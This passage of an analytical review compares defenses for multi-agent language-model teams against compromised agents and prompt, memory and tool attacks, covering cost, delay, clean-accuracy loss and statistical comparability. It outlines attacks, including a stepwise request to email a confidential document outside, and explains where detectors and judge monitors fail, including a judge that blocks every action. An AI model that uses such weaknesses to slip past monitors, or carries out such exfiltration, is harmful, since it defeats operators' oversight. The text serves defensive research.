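Trained detectors shift much of the cost to the period before deployment. An operator can spread this over the tasks the detector later protects:

Cost per task = running cost per task + (cost of training and its data ÷ number of tasks before retraining)

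If the training conversations use as many tokens as 1,000 ordinary tasks, they add 10% to the team's token use over 10,000 tasks and 0.1% over a million. How many tasks the detector can handle before it needs retraining depends on how well it copes with change. G-Safeguard was trained on GPT-4o-mini conversations and did poorly against tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, which suggests that switching the backbone model can make retraining necessary. An operator who adopts a new model every few months might have to pay for new training data each time.

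Labeling the training data adds to the cost. Zhou and colleagues list INFA-GUARD's reliance on synthetic training data and correct labels as a limitation. BlindGuard needs only normal conversations, which an operator may already have in its logs, but someone has to be reasonably sure that they contain no attacks. Its developers trained their models on four Nvidia L40 graphics processors, but the price can't be calculated without the hours of use.

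After training, the detector's own arithmetic is almost free. *BlindGuard* gives formulas for how the work grows with the number of agents (N), the number of channels (E) and the length of the vectors (d):

BlindGuard: E × d + N × d² + N² × d

G-Safeguard: L × (E × d + N × d²) + N × d

where L is the number of layers in G-Safeguard's graph neural network. For 50 agents, 100 channels and vectors of length 512, BlindGuard needs roughly 14 million multiplications. A two-layer G-Safeguard needs about 26 million. The last term in BlindGuard's formula, which comes from comparing every agent with every other, becomes the largest only in teams of more than 512 agents. These formulas omit constant factors and the work of turning replies into vectors, which both detectors require. Even so, Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller backbone models in the experiments, performs about eight billion multiplications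 to produce a single token.

### Waiting time

The only measured delay is small. *BlindGuard* reports that three rounds took an average of 0.53 minutes without the defense and 0.56 minutes with it. The difference is 1.8 seconds, or about 6%, though it could be between 4% and 8% because the times are rounded to a hundredth of a minute. If the agents replied faster because cutting channels gave them less to read, the detector itself took more than 1.8 seconds.

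A checker built on a language model can cause much longer delays, and how long depends on whether its calls run at the same time. In the earlier ring example, if every model writes 50 tokens per second and reads instantly, an agent's message takes 4 seconds and a check takes 12.8. The agents in the ARGUS experiments work simultaneously within a round, so five rounds take 20 seconds without a checker. If all nine checks in each round also run simultaneously, they add 64 seconds in total. Running them one after another uses the same number of tokens and costs the same, but adds 576 seconds, almost ten minutes.

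Running checks in parallel saves less time when agents take turns within a round, as in the G-Safeguard experiments, because each agent has to wait until the previous agent's message has been checked. With one check after each of the 25 turns, the delay in the ring would be about 320 seconds, even if copies for different recipients were checked at the same time.

The judge in the credibility scheme doesn't have to delay the answer. The team weights its members by their scores from earlier questions, so the judge can grade the current answer after the user has received it. The new scores only have to be ready for the next question. An operator with a steady stream of questions could also use slightly outdated scores, since they change by only a percent or two at a time.

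### What else could the same budget buy?

A defense that makes additional model calls should do better than an undefended team with the same budget. Zhou and colleagues plot token use against attack success rate, which helps in choosing between defenses, but none of their baselines is an undefended team that spends the extra tokens on more answers. Li and colleagues compare ARGUS only with Self-Check and G-Safeguard, neither of which makes additional model calls. ARGUS recovered the most task success but also had by far the largest budget, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from correcting messages and how much from more computation.

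The simplest alternative is to add more voters. In the ring, an agent that answers once without reading any messages uses about 700 tokens, so the checker's total overhead of 84,240 tokens equals about 120 such answers. Suppose five agents answer separately, one of them under an attacker's control, and each honest agent is right 70% of the time. If the honest agents' mistakes are independent and always favor the attacker's answer, a majority vote is right 65% of the time, compared with 84% when all five agents are honest. Adding four honest agents uses only 2,800 more tokens and raises the accuracy under attack to 81%, a recovered share of 83%.

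Real agents' mistakes are correlated, particularly if the agents run on the same backbone model. In the extreme case, all the honest agents are right on the same 70% of questions, so the vote is right on 70% with either five or nine voters. The four extra answers use tokens without improving accuracy. Adding voters also doesn't help if the attacker can reach them too, for instance through a shared database.

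Still, there is some evidence for the cheaper approach of having agents answer separately. In the study by Becker and colleagues, separate answers and a vote matched debate. In the Llama 3.2 experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues, separate agents with equal weights beat communicating teams with credibility scores on grade-school arithmetic. The communicating teams did better on the harder MATH problems, where the extra messages and judge calls may have been worth the money, although the two systems also combined their answers differently.

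Voting is much harder to use for plans and reports, where no two answers match exactly. An operator could have a model choose the best of several complete answers, but that model would also use tokens and could be misled by a persuasive falsehood. A fair comparison for such tasks would give both systems the same budget and count the choosing model's usage toward it.

An operator could also spend the money on a stronger model. INFA-GUARD's own calls use GPT-4o tokens equal to 7 to 9% of the agents' tokens. In a team of five that talks for three rounds, this is about as much as one of the 15 agent calls, so the operator could instead ask GPT-4o for one separate answer to each question. An attack on the agents could not change that answer, because it would not depend on their messages. If GPT-4o alone were right as often as the defended team, the operator could drop both the defense and the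 team.

Upgrading all the agents is a less promising use of the money, because undefended Qwen3-235B-A22B teams did so badly on CommonsenseQA. A stronger model may help more outside the conversation, where other agents can't persuade it.

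## How much accuracy is lost when nobody is lying?

A defense runs on every task, and most tasks in an ordinary deployment probably involve no attack. It can still cost right answers there, by silencing an honest agent, rewriting a true statement or making agents ignore good evidence. The clean loss measures the damage:

Clean loss = undefended clean accuracy − defended clean accuracy

It can be negative, because a defense may also correct honest mistakes.

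### Silencing honest agents

Suppose no attacker controls any agent in the ring. B has looked up the length of each planet's day and answers Jupiter, while the other four misremember and answer Saturn. With the similarities used earlier (0.9 between agents that agree, 0.5 between agents that disagree), BlindGuard's anomaly score is −0.60 for B and −0.84 for each of the others. B has the highest score, so the program cuts its channels and Saturn wins four to one. Without the detector, B might have persuaded its neighbors A and C, and Jupiter would have won three to two.

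Becker and colleagues measured how much one well-informed agent improves a team's accuracy. Besides the false passages, they gave some agents true passages that supported the right answer. On the commonsense questions, giving a true passage to one agent in three raised the accuracy of the team's vote by 3.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. Giving one to all three raised it by 5.2 to 8.1 points, so informing a single agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from informing all three. On the factual questions, informing all three raised accuracy by 14 to 16 points, and informing one produced 27% to 50% of that gain, although these estimates come from only 98 questions. True passages did not help on the moral questions, where the teams already did well.

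A detector that silenced the informed agent before the others read its messages could lose most of this gain. One misinformed agent lowered accuracy on the same commonsense questions by 4.2 to 6.3 points, slightly more than one informed agent raised it. If lone dissenters were right as often as they were wrong, silencing all of them would therefore improve accuracy very little.

The damage from flagging an honest agent also depends on the agent's position in the network. *BlindGuard* describes a star network in which the detector missed the attacker and flagged the honest agent at the center. The mistake happened to help, because the false claim could reach the center but go no further. With no attacker, flagging the center would have stopped all discussion, since the outer agents can communicate only through it.

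### BlindGuard and G-Safeguard without an attack

*BlindGuard* also reports what its detector and G-Safeguard do to accuracy when there is nobody to detect. The teams ran on GPT-4o-mini and answered CommonsenseQA questions from the prompt-attack and memory-attack experiments, this time without the attacks:

| Clean accuracy | Chain | Random | Star | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-attack questions, no defense | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
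| Prompt-attack questions, G-Safeguard | 90.0% | 91.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Prompt-attack questions, BlindGuard | 90.0% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Memory-attack questions, no defense | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Memory-attack questions, G-Safeguard | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Memory-attack questions, BlindGuard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The values are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each test had 60 questions. If so, the undefended teams answered 456 of 480 questions correctly, and the teams with either defense answered 455, a net loss of only one.

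The test is lenient, though. The undefended teams made no mistakes on the memory-attack questions, so it is very unlikely that only a minority of agents knew the answer to any of them. The sample is also small. A defense that makes 5% of right answers wrong would have about a 5% chance of causing no errors in 60 questions. Running the same questions in four topologies adds less information than running four separate sets of questions would.

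More importantly, these teams may not have needed to talk. Becker and colleagues tested agents without any misinformation and found that debating, rather than answering separately and voting, changed accuracy by at most 4 points in either direction. If messages contribute so little, removing some of them can't lower accuracy much. BlindGuard normally flags three agents in every team. If it did so here, it cut off three honest agents on every question and the answers still hardly changed, which would be due more to the questions than to the detector. The result doesn't carry over to a team that splits a plan or a program among its members.

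### Rewriting true statements

A checker that judges every sentence has many chances to be wrong. Suppose five honest agents each write six sentences per round for three rounds, and STAR's verifier wrongly rejects 1% of true sentences with high confidence. If one such rejection is enough to remove an agent's vote, each agent has about a one-in-six chance of losing its vote, and at least one of the five loses it in about 60% of conversations. The other agents also read the verifier's false correction. ARGUS deliberately makes its corrections persuasive, so a wrong one could be hard to undo.

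A good verifier could also correct honest mistakes and so raise accuracy when nobody is lying, which makes it uncertain whether the overall effect is a gain or a loss. Neither Luo and colleagues nor Ebrahimi and colleagues report accuracy without an attack, so the accuracy lost to STAR and to the credibility scores in that case is unknown. Measuring the loss for ARGUS would require comparing the 87.47% task success that Li and colleagues measured without an attack or a defense with the success of the same teams when ARGUS is running and nobody is lying.

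Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues called this cost the "multi-agent security tax" in a 2025 paper with that title. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes it as an observed trade-off in which tighter control and monitoring reduce harmful behavior but make agents worse at collaborating and completing tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes such trade-offs in its definition of the field. *BlindGuard*'s figures suggest that the tax is close to zero on easy quiz questions.

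The number of false positives doesn't measure how much clean accuracy a defense loses. If a defense wrongly blocks an action, the agent may still reach the right answer by trying again or taking another route, though this takes more time and tokens.

### Distrusting good evidence

The one-sentence warning tested by Becker and colleagues tells agents that extra information may be unreliable, even when it is perfectly sound. To measure the cost, they repeated the debates with true passages and with no passages. Averaged over their three models and three sets of questions, the warning changed accuracy by this many points:

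| Passage | Team votes | Last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|
| False, read by one agent of three | +3.9 | +7.2 |
| False, read by all three | +12.7 | +15.8 |
| True, read by one agent of three | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| True, read by all three | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| None | −0.6 | −1.3 |

Becker and colleagues conclude that the warning does not significantly reduce accuracy under voting when the passages are true. With true passages or none, the changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, and all 27 confidence intervals included zero. Under the last-speaker rule (which they call consensus), two of the 27 intervals excluded zero. Both were for GLM-4.7-Flash on the commonsense questions, where accuracy fell by 5 points when all three agents had read a true passage and by 7 points when none had read a passage. With 27 intervals at the 95% level, one or two would exclude zero by chance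 even if the warning had no effect, so these two results are weak evidence of a problem with that model.

The warning may still reduce accuracy. With only 98 to 148 questions per comparison, a real loss of several percentage points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. When all three agents had read a true passage and the last speaker decided the answer, the warning lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

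The results on the factual questions, where true passages helped most, also look like distrust of good evidence. Under voting, when all agents had read a true passage, the warning lowered the three models' accuracy by 3, 4 and 6 points, roughly a quarter of what the passages had added. All three models answered the same 98 questions, so this may still be chance. If the loss is real, it would matter most to operators whose agents depend on retrieved documents for facts they don't know.

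### A defense that rejects everything

Without a clean test, a useless defense can look perfect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. It tests ShadowMem, a defense for single agents, against users who spread a harmful request over several harmless-looking steps. One such user asks the agent to find a confidential strategy document, then look up an outside contact, and then email the document to that contact. In ShadowMem, a small language model keeps notes on anything relevant to security. Before each action, the same model, acting as a judge, reads the notes and approves or rejects the action.

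Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared several versions. Here "benign utility" is the share of harmless tasks that the defended agent completes correctly:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Judge without notes, untrained GPT-5-mini | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Judge without notes, trained Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Judge with notes, untrained (either model) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
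| Judge with notes, trained Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained judge with notes stopped every attack by rejecting every action, so the agent could not complete any harmless tasks. The table's middle column alone would make this version look like the best defense and the trained one look second best.

The difference came from training, which rewarded the model for each correct decision, whether it approved a harmless action or rejected a harmful one, so it could no longer do well by rejecting everything. The notes also have to record what the user wants. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues removed that part, benign utility fell from 94.4% to 83.3%, while the share of successful attacks rose only from 8.3% to 12.5%.

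These percentages come from very few tasks. Of 88 harmless tasks, 70 were used for training, which leaves 18 for the test, so 94.4% means 17 of 18. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%. This uncertainty hardly affects the finding that the untrained version was useless, but it makes it hard to judge how much performance the trained version loses on harmless tasks.

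Cutting every channel between agents is the team equivalent of rejecting everything. No false claim could spread, so the attack success rate would stay where it was before the agents exchanged messages. The team might not lose much clean accuracy on multiple-choice questions, for the reasons given above. To show the accuracy that such a defense loses, a clean test must include tasks that agents can't complete alone.

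### How common must attacks be?

Whether a clean loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a defense gains G points of accuracy on attacked tasks and loses L points on clean ones, and a share p of all tasks is under attack. The average change in accuracy is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only if

p > L ÷ (G + L)

ARGUS gained 7.2 points of task success on average. If its clean loss were 1 point, it would improve overall success only if more than 12% of tasks were under attack. The break-even share for other values of L, none of them measured, would be:

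| Clean loss (L) | ARGUS, G = 7.2 | STAR, G = 36.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 6% | 1% |
| 1 point | 12% | 3% |
| 2 points | 22% | 5% |
| 5 points | 41% | 12% |

The two columns show that an unmeasured loss of a point or two can decide whether a defense with a moderate gain is worth using. Because they come from different tasks and attacks, they can't establish that STAR is the better defense.

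The warning has been tested with both false and true passages. If all three agents read the same passage, the averages above imply that the warning breaks even when 12% of passages are false, if the agents vote, or 15%, if the last speaker decides. Becker and colleagues add the gain with false passages to the change with true ones and report the sum as a net benefit, which weights the two cases equally, as if half of all passages were false. If the average losses in the table are real, an operator whose sources are wrong one time in fifty should expect a small net loss instead.

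When attacks are rare, the acceptable clean loss is too small for the existing tests to detect. If one task in a hundred is attacked, a gain of 7.2 points offsets a clean loss of at most 0.07 points, or about one answer in 1,400. Even a loss of a full point takes a large test to detect. Suppose a defense turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. An evaluation would need about 2,000 questions for the net loss of 1 point to be twice its standard error, compared with the 60 or so in *BlindGuard*'s clean tests.

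The formula gives all wrong answers equal weight. But an attacker will usually plant a false claim that does damage, whereas honest mistakes are more or less random. If a wrong answer under attack is ten times as harmful as one on a clean task, G is multiplied by ten, and the break-even share for ARGUS with a 1-point loss drops from 12% to 1.4%. This is probably the best argument for accepting some loss of accuracy on clean tasks in a system that handles money or medical advice.

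A detector's flags are also less reliable when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 agents are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest agents, it will flag 95 malicious agents and 495 honest ones. Only 16% of its flags will be right. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of honest agents.

In a team of five honest agents, a detector that wrongly flags each agent 5% of the time will flag at least one in 23% of tasks, if its errors are independent. If it decides independently in each of three rounds, the figure rises to 54%. Suppose instead that it decides only once, flagged agents lose their votes, and each agent is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right 84% of the time with five agents and 78% with four (with ties settled by a coin toss), so the defense lowers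 the accuracy of honest teams by about 1.2 points on average. With a gain of 7.2 points under attack, the defense raises average accuracy only if more than 14% of teams are under attack. If 1% of agents are malicious and no team has more than one, only 5% of teams are under attack, so the defense lowers average accuracy.

A stricter threshold could change this result. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of honest agents, the accuracy loss in teams without attackers would fall to about 0.3 points. Even if the detector then missed more attackers and the gain fell to 6 points, the break-even share would be about 4%, just below the 5% of teams under attack.

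## Why can the figures of different papers not be compared directly?

Several later papers use G-Safeguard, Wang and colleagues' detector, as a baseline. Because the defense is the same, differences in its results come from how each team ran its experiment. In the table, all agents run on GPT-4o-mini, and each arrow goes from the result without a defense to the result with G-Safeguard. The two ASR columns are for random topologies.

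| Attack | ASR@3 in *BlindGuard* | ASR@3 in the tests of Zhou and colleagues | Task success in the tests of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 42.0% → 19.0% | 59.3% → 31.7% | 67.7% → 68.3% |
| Memory or database | 24.7% → 7.0% | 38.3% → 18.0% | 65.8% → 67.5% |
| Tool | 39.8% → 5.1% | 67.5% → 13.1% | 68.8% → 70.5% |

The first two columns use the same question sets (CommonsenseQA for the prompt attack, PoisonRAG for the memory attack and InjecAgent for the tool attack), but it is unclear in which column G-Safeguard does better. Under prompt attacks, it lowers ASR by more points in the second column (27.6 against 23.0) but by a larger percentage in the first (55% against 47%). The other two rows show the same pattern. On MMLU, which the table leaves out, the two papers report similar results (41.0% → 19.0% and 41.0% → 17.5%).

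In the third column, G-Safeguard raises the average success of GPT-4o-mini teams only slightly, from 67.4% to 68.8%. But this column uses a different score, different attacks and different tasks, such as planning and debugging. The database attack has no malicious agent to isolate, and the toxicity of the answers rose slightly with G-Safeguard, from 4.95 to 5.19. Under tool attacks, toxicity fell by almost half, from 5.78 to 3.01, while success rose by less than two points. G-Safeguard did keep false claims out of those answers, but the success rates alone don't show this.

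Two defenses can also rank differently in different papers. On the tasks of Li and colleagues, ARGUS raised success by 7.2 points on average over four backbone models, and G-Safeguard did not change it. When Luo and colleagues tested both on multiple-choice questions, teams with G-Safeguard were right 7 to 12 points more often than teams with ARGUS. Silencing an agent does little harm to accuracy when the others can answer the question alone, which probably explains part of the reversal.

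### Where the gap opens

*BlindGuard* and Zhou and colleagues both give the ASR after every round, so we can see when their results for the same defense diverge:

| Attack | Source | No defense, round 1 → round 3 | G-Safeguard, round 1 → round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | *BlindGuard* | 32.0% → 42.0% | 19.0% → 19.0% |
| Prompt | Zhou and colleagues | 36.0% → 59.3% | 31.7% → 31.7% |
| Memory | *BlindGuard* | 12.3% → 24.7% | 2.0% → 7.0% |
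| Memory | Zhou and colleagues | 27.3% → 38.3% | 17.3% → 18.0% |
| Tool | *BlindGuard* | 33.6% → 39.8% | 7.9% → 5.1% |
| Tool | Zhou and colleagues | 37.5% → 67.5% | 9.3% → 13.1% |

Under prompt and tool attacks, the undefended teams start only four points apart. False answers then spread much further in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, adding 23 and 30 points, compared with 10 and 6 in *BlindGuard*. Under memory attacks, the spread is about the same in both (11 and 12 points), and the whole gap is already present after round 1. The experiments must therefore differ in at least two ways, one that affects how easily agents persuade each other and one that affects how many are wrong at the start.

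The appendices don't give enough detail to explain why the two papers' figures differ. Denser random graphs would produce more spread, as would a different version of GPT-4o-mini, but neither paper gives the density of its graphs or a dated version of the model. For memory attacks, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini decide whether each answer matched the correct one. *BlindGuard* doesn't say how it graded these answers, and a more lenient grader could account for part of a 15-point gap in round 1.

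Team size is a less likely cause. Most ASR figures in both papers are multiples of 1/300, as 60 questions and five scored agents would produce. Every attacked team in *BlindGuard* has three compromised agents, yet some of its ASRs are below 5%, which would hardly be possible if the score included the attackers' own answers. Both papers therefore seem to have scored five honest agents per team, which would make the teams in *BlindGuard* eight strong. If so, their ASR is narrower than the usual definition, which counts every agent in the team, and replacing an attacker does not automatically lower INFA-GUARD's ASR. Zhou and colleagues do not give the number of attackers in their main tests, so the two papers could still differ in that number.

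Wang and colleagues, who introduced G-Safeguard, reported that it lowered the ASR of tool attacks on GPT-4o-mini agents from 37.6% to 3.5% on average over four topologies. *BlindGuard* reports a reasonably close average drop, from 44.1% to 6.8%. The undefended ASR reported by Zhou and colleagues is much higher, at 67.5%, but it covers only random graphs.

### Telling the detector how many attackers there are

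In *BlindGuard*, exactly three agents are compromised in every attacked team, and every detector flags exactly three. The paper justifies this rule as a way to keep the comparison fair, because some detectors give all agents high scores and would silence the whole team under a simple threshold. The rule treats the detectors equally, but it also gives each one the number of compromised agents, which an operator would not know.

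Flagging the three highest-scoring agents helps a good detector most. G-Safeguard's AUC under prompt attacks is above 0.98 throughout, so its three highest scores nearly always belong to the three attackers. If it flagged every agent above a threshold instead, it could flag one agent or five, even with the same ranking. Zhou and colleagues don't mention using the top-three rule in their own run of G-Safeguard. If they used a threshold, that may be one reason why its ASR was already 12.7 points higher after round 1 of the prompt attack.

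*BlindGuard* includes a second version of its own detector that flags every agent above a fixed score, however many there are. The averages over the four topologies on CommonsenseQA are:

| ASR@3, GPT-4o-mini | Prompt attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 41.9% | 24.8% |
| BlindGuard, flags exactly three | 24.9% | 8.2% |
| BlindGuard, flags all above a threshold | 25.7% | 11.1% |

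The threshold version keeps 95% of the reduction under prompt attacks and 82% under memory attacks. Most of the loss occurs in random graphs and stars, where ASR under memory attacks rises from about 9% to about 15%.

This is encouraging for BlindGuard, but its threshold of 0.5 needs an explanation. The anomaly score is the negative of an agent's average similarity to the team. By that formula, three agents in a team of eight can't all score above 0.5, because they would have to point away from the team's average while making up a large part of it. The program must therefore rescale the scores, and the paper doesn't say how. If the developers chose the scale after looking at attacked teams, the defense would still depend on some knowledge of the attack.

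A wrong guess about the number of attackers weakens a defense more. In another test, the detectors could flag only two agents. The undefended figures match those of the prompt attack on MMLU, so three agents were presumably compromised as usual. BlindGuard's average ASR was 27.7%, compared with 21.8% when it could flag three agents and 37.6% without a defense. Flagging one agent fewer thus removed more than a third of the reduction in ASR, and G-Safeguard lost about the same share. Apart from the clean test in the previous section, which had no attackers, *BlindGuard* includes no test with fewer than three attackers. With one or two, flagging three agents would silence at least one honest agent in every round.

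### Attacks that the detector has not seen

A trained detector also gains an advantage if the test uses the same type of attack as the training data. *BlindGuard* measured this by training G-Safeguard on prompt attacks and testing it on memory attacks, with CommonsenseQA questions in both cases. BlindGuard went through the same transfer test, although it never sees real attacks in training. The figures are again averages over four topologies:

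| Memory attack on CommonsenseQA | AUC | ASR@3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | – | 24.8% |
| G-Safeguard, main test | 0.95 | 5.3% |
| G-Safeguard, trained on prompt attacks | 0.61 | 14.9% |
| BlindGuard, main test | 0.75 | 8.2% |
| BlindGuard, transfer test | 0.76 | 9.4% |

When the type of attack changes between training and testing, G-Safeguard loses half of its effect and falls behind BlindGuard. Which detector is better therefore depends on whether the operator can predict the attack. Two papers could rank the detectors in opposite order, and both report their results correctly, if only one of them trains and tests on the same type of attack.

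G-Safeguard cut ASR by ten points even though its AUC of 0.61 is not far above guessing. Much of that drop may come from having fewer open channels, since other detectors with a poor AUC also lowered ASR somewhat. A low ASR on a new attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognizes the attack.

The transfer test covers one direction and one set of questions. Detectors might transfer better from memory attacks to prompt attacks than the other way around. Transfer to tool attacks could be harder still, because the harm is an action rather than a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-GUARD on several topologies, two backbone models and teams of up to 50 agents, but they report no result for an attack type left out of training. INFA-GUARD learns from labeled attacks, as G-Safeguard does, so its lead could shrink in the same way on an attack type it wasn't trained on.

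### Baselines that do worse than no defense

Authors who propose a defense usually run the competing ones themselves, and the results can be surprisingly bad. Zhou and colleagues found these figures for prompt attacks on grade-school arithmetic with GPT-4o-mini agents:

| Defense | ASR, round 1 | ASR, round 3 | Correct votes, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 18.0% | 81.7% |
| AgentXposed, redirecting suspects | 9.3% | 26.7% | 75.0% |
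| AgentSafe | 7.0% | 31.3% | 71.7% |
| AgentXposed, removing suspects | 10.7% | 35.7% | 65.0% |

All three defended teams ended with more wrong agents than the undefended team. Most of the harm came after round 1, so the defenses seem to have either made agents more willing to adopt wrong answers or weakened the agents that had right ones. With Qwen3-235B-A22B, all three defended teams ended with slightly fewer wrong agents than the undefended team's 11.0%.

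This is partly because the defense doesn't match the attack. AgentSafe controls which agents may see sensitive data and checks their identities, but a wrong sum isn't sensitive, and the agent that sends it is who it claims to be. Under tool attacks on Qwen3 agents, AgentSafe had the lowest ASR of all the defenses, at 0.3% compared with 3.7% for INFA-GUARD. A reader who knew only the arithmetic results would dismiss a defense that works against tool attacks.

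A detector can raise ASR for a simpler reason, by cutting off the wrong agents. In *BlindGuard*, the general-purpose method DOMINANT raised ASR from 24.0% to 34.3% under memory attacks in random graphs. Its AUC there was only 0.38, so most of the agents it cut off were probably honest, while the attackers could keep communicating.

Comparison with such baselines can make a defense look better than it is. INFA-GUARD's arithmetic ASR of 6.7% is 29 points lower than the worst AgentXposed version's but only 11 points lower than the undefended team's, and G-Safeguard's ASR is also 6.7%. The gain over the undefended team is the safer figure to quote. Neither paper reports how much effort went into adjusting each baseline to the new tasks.

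### Teams with the same exposure

The undefended team isn't always the right comparison either. Suppose an agent working alone is right on 80% of two-option questions, and on 40% after it has read a false passage. In a three-agent debate with one misinformed member, the team is right 75% of the time. That looks like a gain of 35 points from discussion. But if the three agents simply answered separately and voted, and their errors were independent, the vote would be right in two situations:

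Both uninformed agents are right: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

One of them is right and so is the misinformed agent: 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.128

The vote would be right about 77% of the time, so in this invented example the discussion lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The team withstood the false passage because two of its members had never read it.

Becker and colleagues call the separate vote an exposure-matched baseline because it has the same number of misinformed agents as the debate. In their comparison, debate with one misinformed agent out of three was 7 to 12 points worse than the vote on the moral questions for all three models. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than the vote, although Llama-3.3 teams did about 7 points worse with debate on the commonsense questions.

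Differences in prompts can make figures incomparable even when exposure is matched. On the factual questions, Becker and colleagues found that the debate's system prompt alone lowered the accuracy of a single Llama-3.3 agent from 64% to 53%, with no false passage and no other agents. This 11-point drop is larger than ARGUS's average gain. They also tested whether the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, could explain the results for Llama-3.3, and found that it changed the accuracy of the matched vote by at most 4 points.

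The studies of defenses lack a matched vote of this kind, but the results of Zhou and colleagues allow a rough substitute. An undefended team that stops after round 1 faces the same attackers and has less time to be persuaded. Averaged over the prompt and memory attacks on both backbone models, the share of questions on which the majority vote was right is:

| Team | Correct votes |
|---|---|
| No defense, three rounds | 55.6% |
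| No defense, stopped after round 1 | 75.0% |
| G-Safeguard, three rounds | 83.5% |
| INFA-GUARD, three rounds | 88.6% |

Stopping early achieves 70% of G-Safeguard's accuracy gain and 59% of INFA-GUARD's, and it costs less than running the undefended team. On grade-school arithmetic, it matches both defenses exactly with either backbone model. The defenses still add 8 to 14 points on average over stopping early, which is a fairer measure of their value on these questions than the 28 to 33 points they add over an undefended team that keeps exchanging messages.

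Agents already read some messages in round 1, so a vote without any communication might do even better. But on tasks where agents need each other's work, stopping after one round would presumably lower accuracy even when no agent is lying.

The share of attackers matters for the same reason. Luo and colleagues used two attackers in a team of five, *BlindGuard* apparently used three in a team of eight, and Li and colleagues used one in teams of three to six. If every honest agent starts with the right answer, two attackers in a team of five must persuade one honest agent to win the vote. Three attackers in a team of eight must persuade one to tie and two to win, and one attacker in a team of six must persuade three to win. A defense that saves one agent from the false claim would therefore correct the vote in the team of five but make no difference in the team of six.

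### How much could be chance?

Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of 108 independent tasks, the number in the dataset of Li and colleagues. The usual formula for the margin of error at the 95% level is

Margin = 1.96 × √(success rate × failure rate ÷ number of tasks)

which gives 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 108), or about 9 percentage points. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%. With 60 questions, the apparent number in *BlindGuard* and in most tests of Zhou and colleagues, the margin is almost 12 points. With the 400 questions per set that Luo and colleagues used, it is 4.5.

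When two systems are tested on different tasks, the difference between their success rates has a larger margin of error than either rate alone. If one system succeeds on 76 of 108 tasks and the other on 84 of another 108, the gain is 7.4 points, but its margin of error is nearly 12 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

Running both systems on the same tasks usually narrows the margin. Tasks that both systems complete, or both fail, then say nothing about the difference, and only the tasks where they disagree count. If the defense fixes some tasks and breaks others, the margin is

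Margin = 1.96 × √(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² ÷ tasks) ÷ tasks

The same gain of eight tasks can then be more or less certain:

| Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | Gain | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 7.4 points | ±4.9 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.4 points | ±6.1 |
| 24 | 16 | 7.4 points | ±11.4 |

The gain is probably real in the first two rows, but pairing hardly helps in the third. Success rates alone don't show which row applies. The average gain of 7.2 points for ARGUS is taken over twelve combinations of model and attack. ARGUS does better in all twelve, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, but the combinations reuse the same tasks and so are not independent experiments. In the same paper, G-Safeguard's gain of 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini is far too small to distinguish from no effect or a modest loss.

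Becker and colleagues compared systems with two paired methods, a bootstrap and a permutation test. The bootstrap randomly draws a new set of questions from the original set, with repeats allowed and the size unchanged, and recalculates the difference between the two systems. The middle 95% of the differences from 10,000 such sets form the confidence interval. The permutation test randomly swaps the two systems' labels on each question and counts how often this produces a difference as large as the real one. Where they had repeated a debate with several random seeds, they averaged the outcomes for each question before pairing, so that repeats were not counted as additional questions. Each comparison had 98 to 183 questions, and even with pairing, many of the intervals span ten points or more.

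ASR looks more precise than it is because each question contributes answers from several agents. Sixty questions with five scored agents give 300 answers, but agents that read each other's messages tend to be wrong together. If they always agreed, the 300 answers would carry no more information than 60. *BlindGuard* reports an ASR of 19.0% for G-Safeguard under prompt attacks. The margin of error is about 4 points if the agents are independent and 10 if they always agree, and the true margin lies somewhere between.

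This also affects the comparison between the two papers. Their undefended ASRs under prompt attacks, 42.0% and 59.3%, differ by 17.3 points. The margin of error for that difference is 8 points if the agents are independent and almost 18 if they always agree, so chance could only just explain the gap if they always agree, and it probably doesn't. The gap for tool attacks is 28 points, which is too large for chance under either assumption. Pairing can't help here because the experiments were separate and we don't know whether they used the same questions.

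The error bars that Zhou and colleagues show for chains, trees and stars measure how much a score varies between these topologies, not how much it varies between sets of questions. A defense could therefore score almost the same in all three and still outperform other defenses only because the questions were easy.

### Which models, and whose false claims?

*BlindGuard*, Zhou and colleagues, and Li and colleagues have only one backbone model in common, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. Their other backbones are GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-flash, DeepSeek-V3 and three sizes of Qwen3, all from 2024 or the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and Luo and colleagues included GPT-5-Nano, a small model. None of these experiments used one of the most capable models of 2026 as a backbone.

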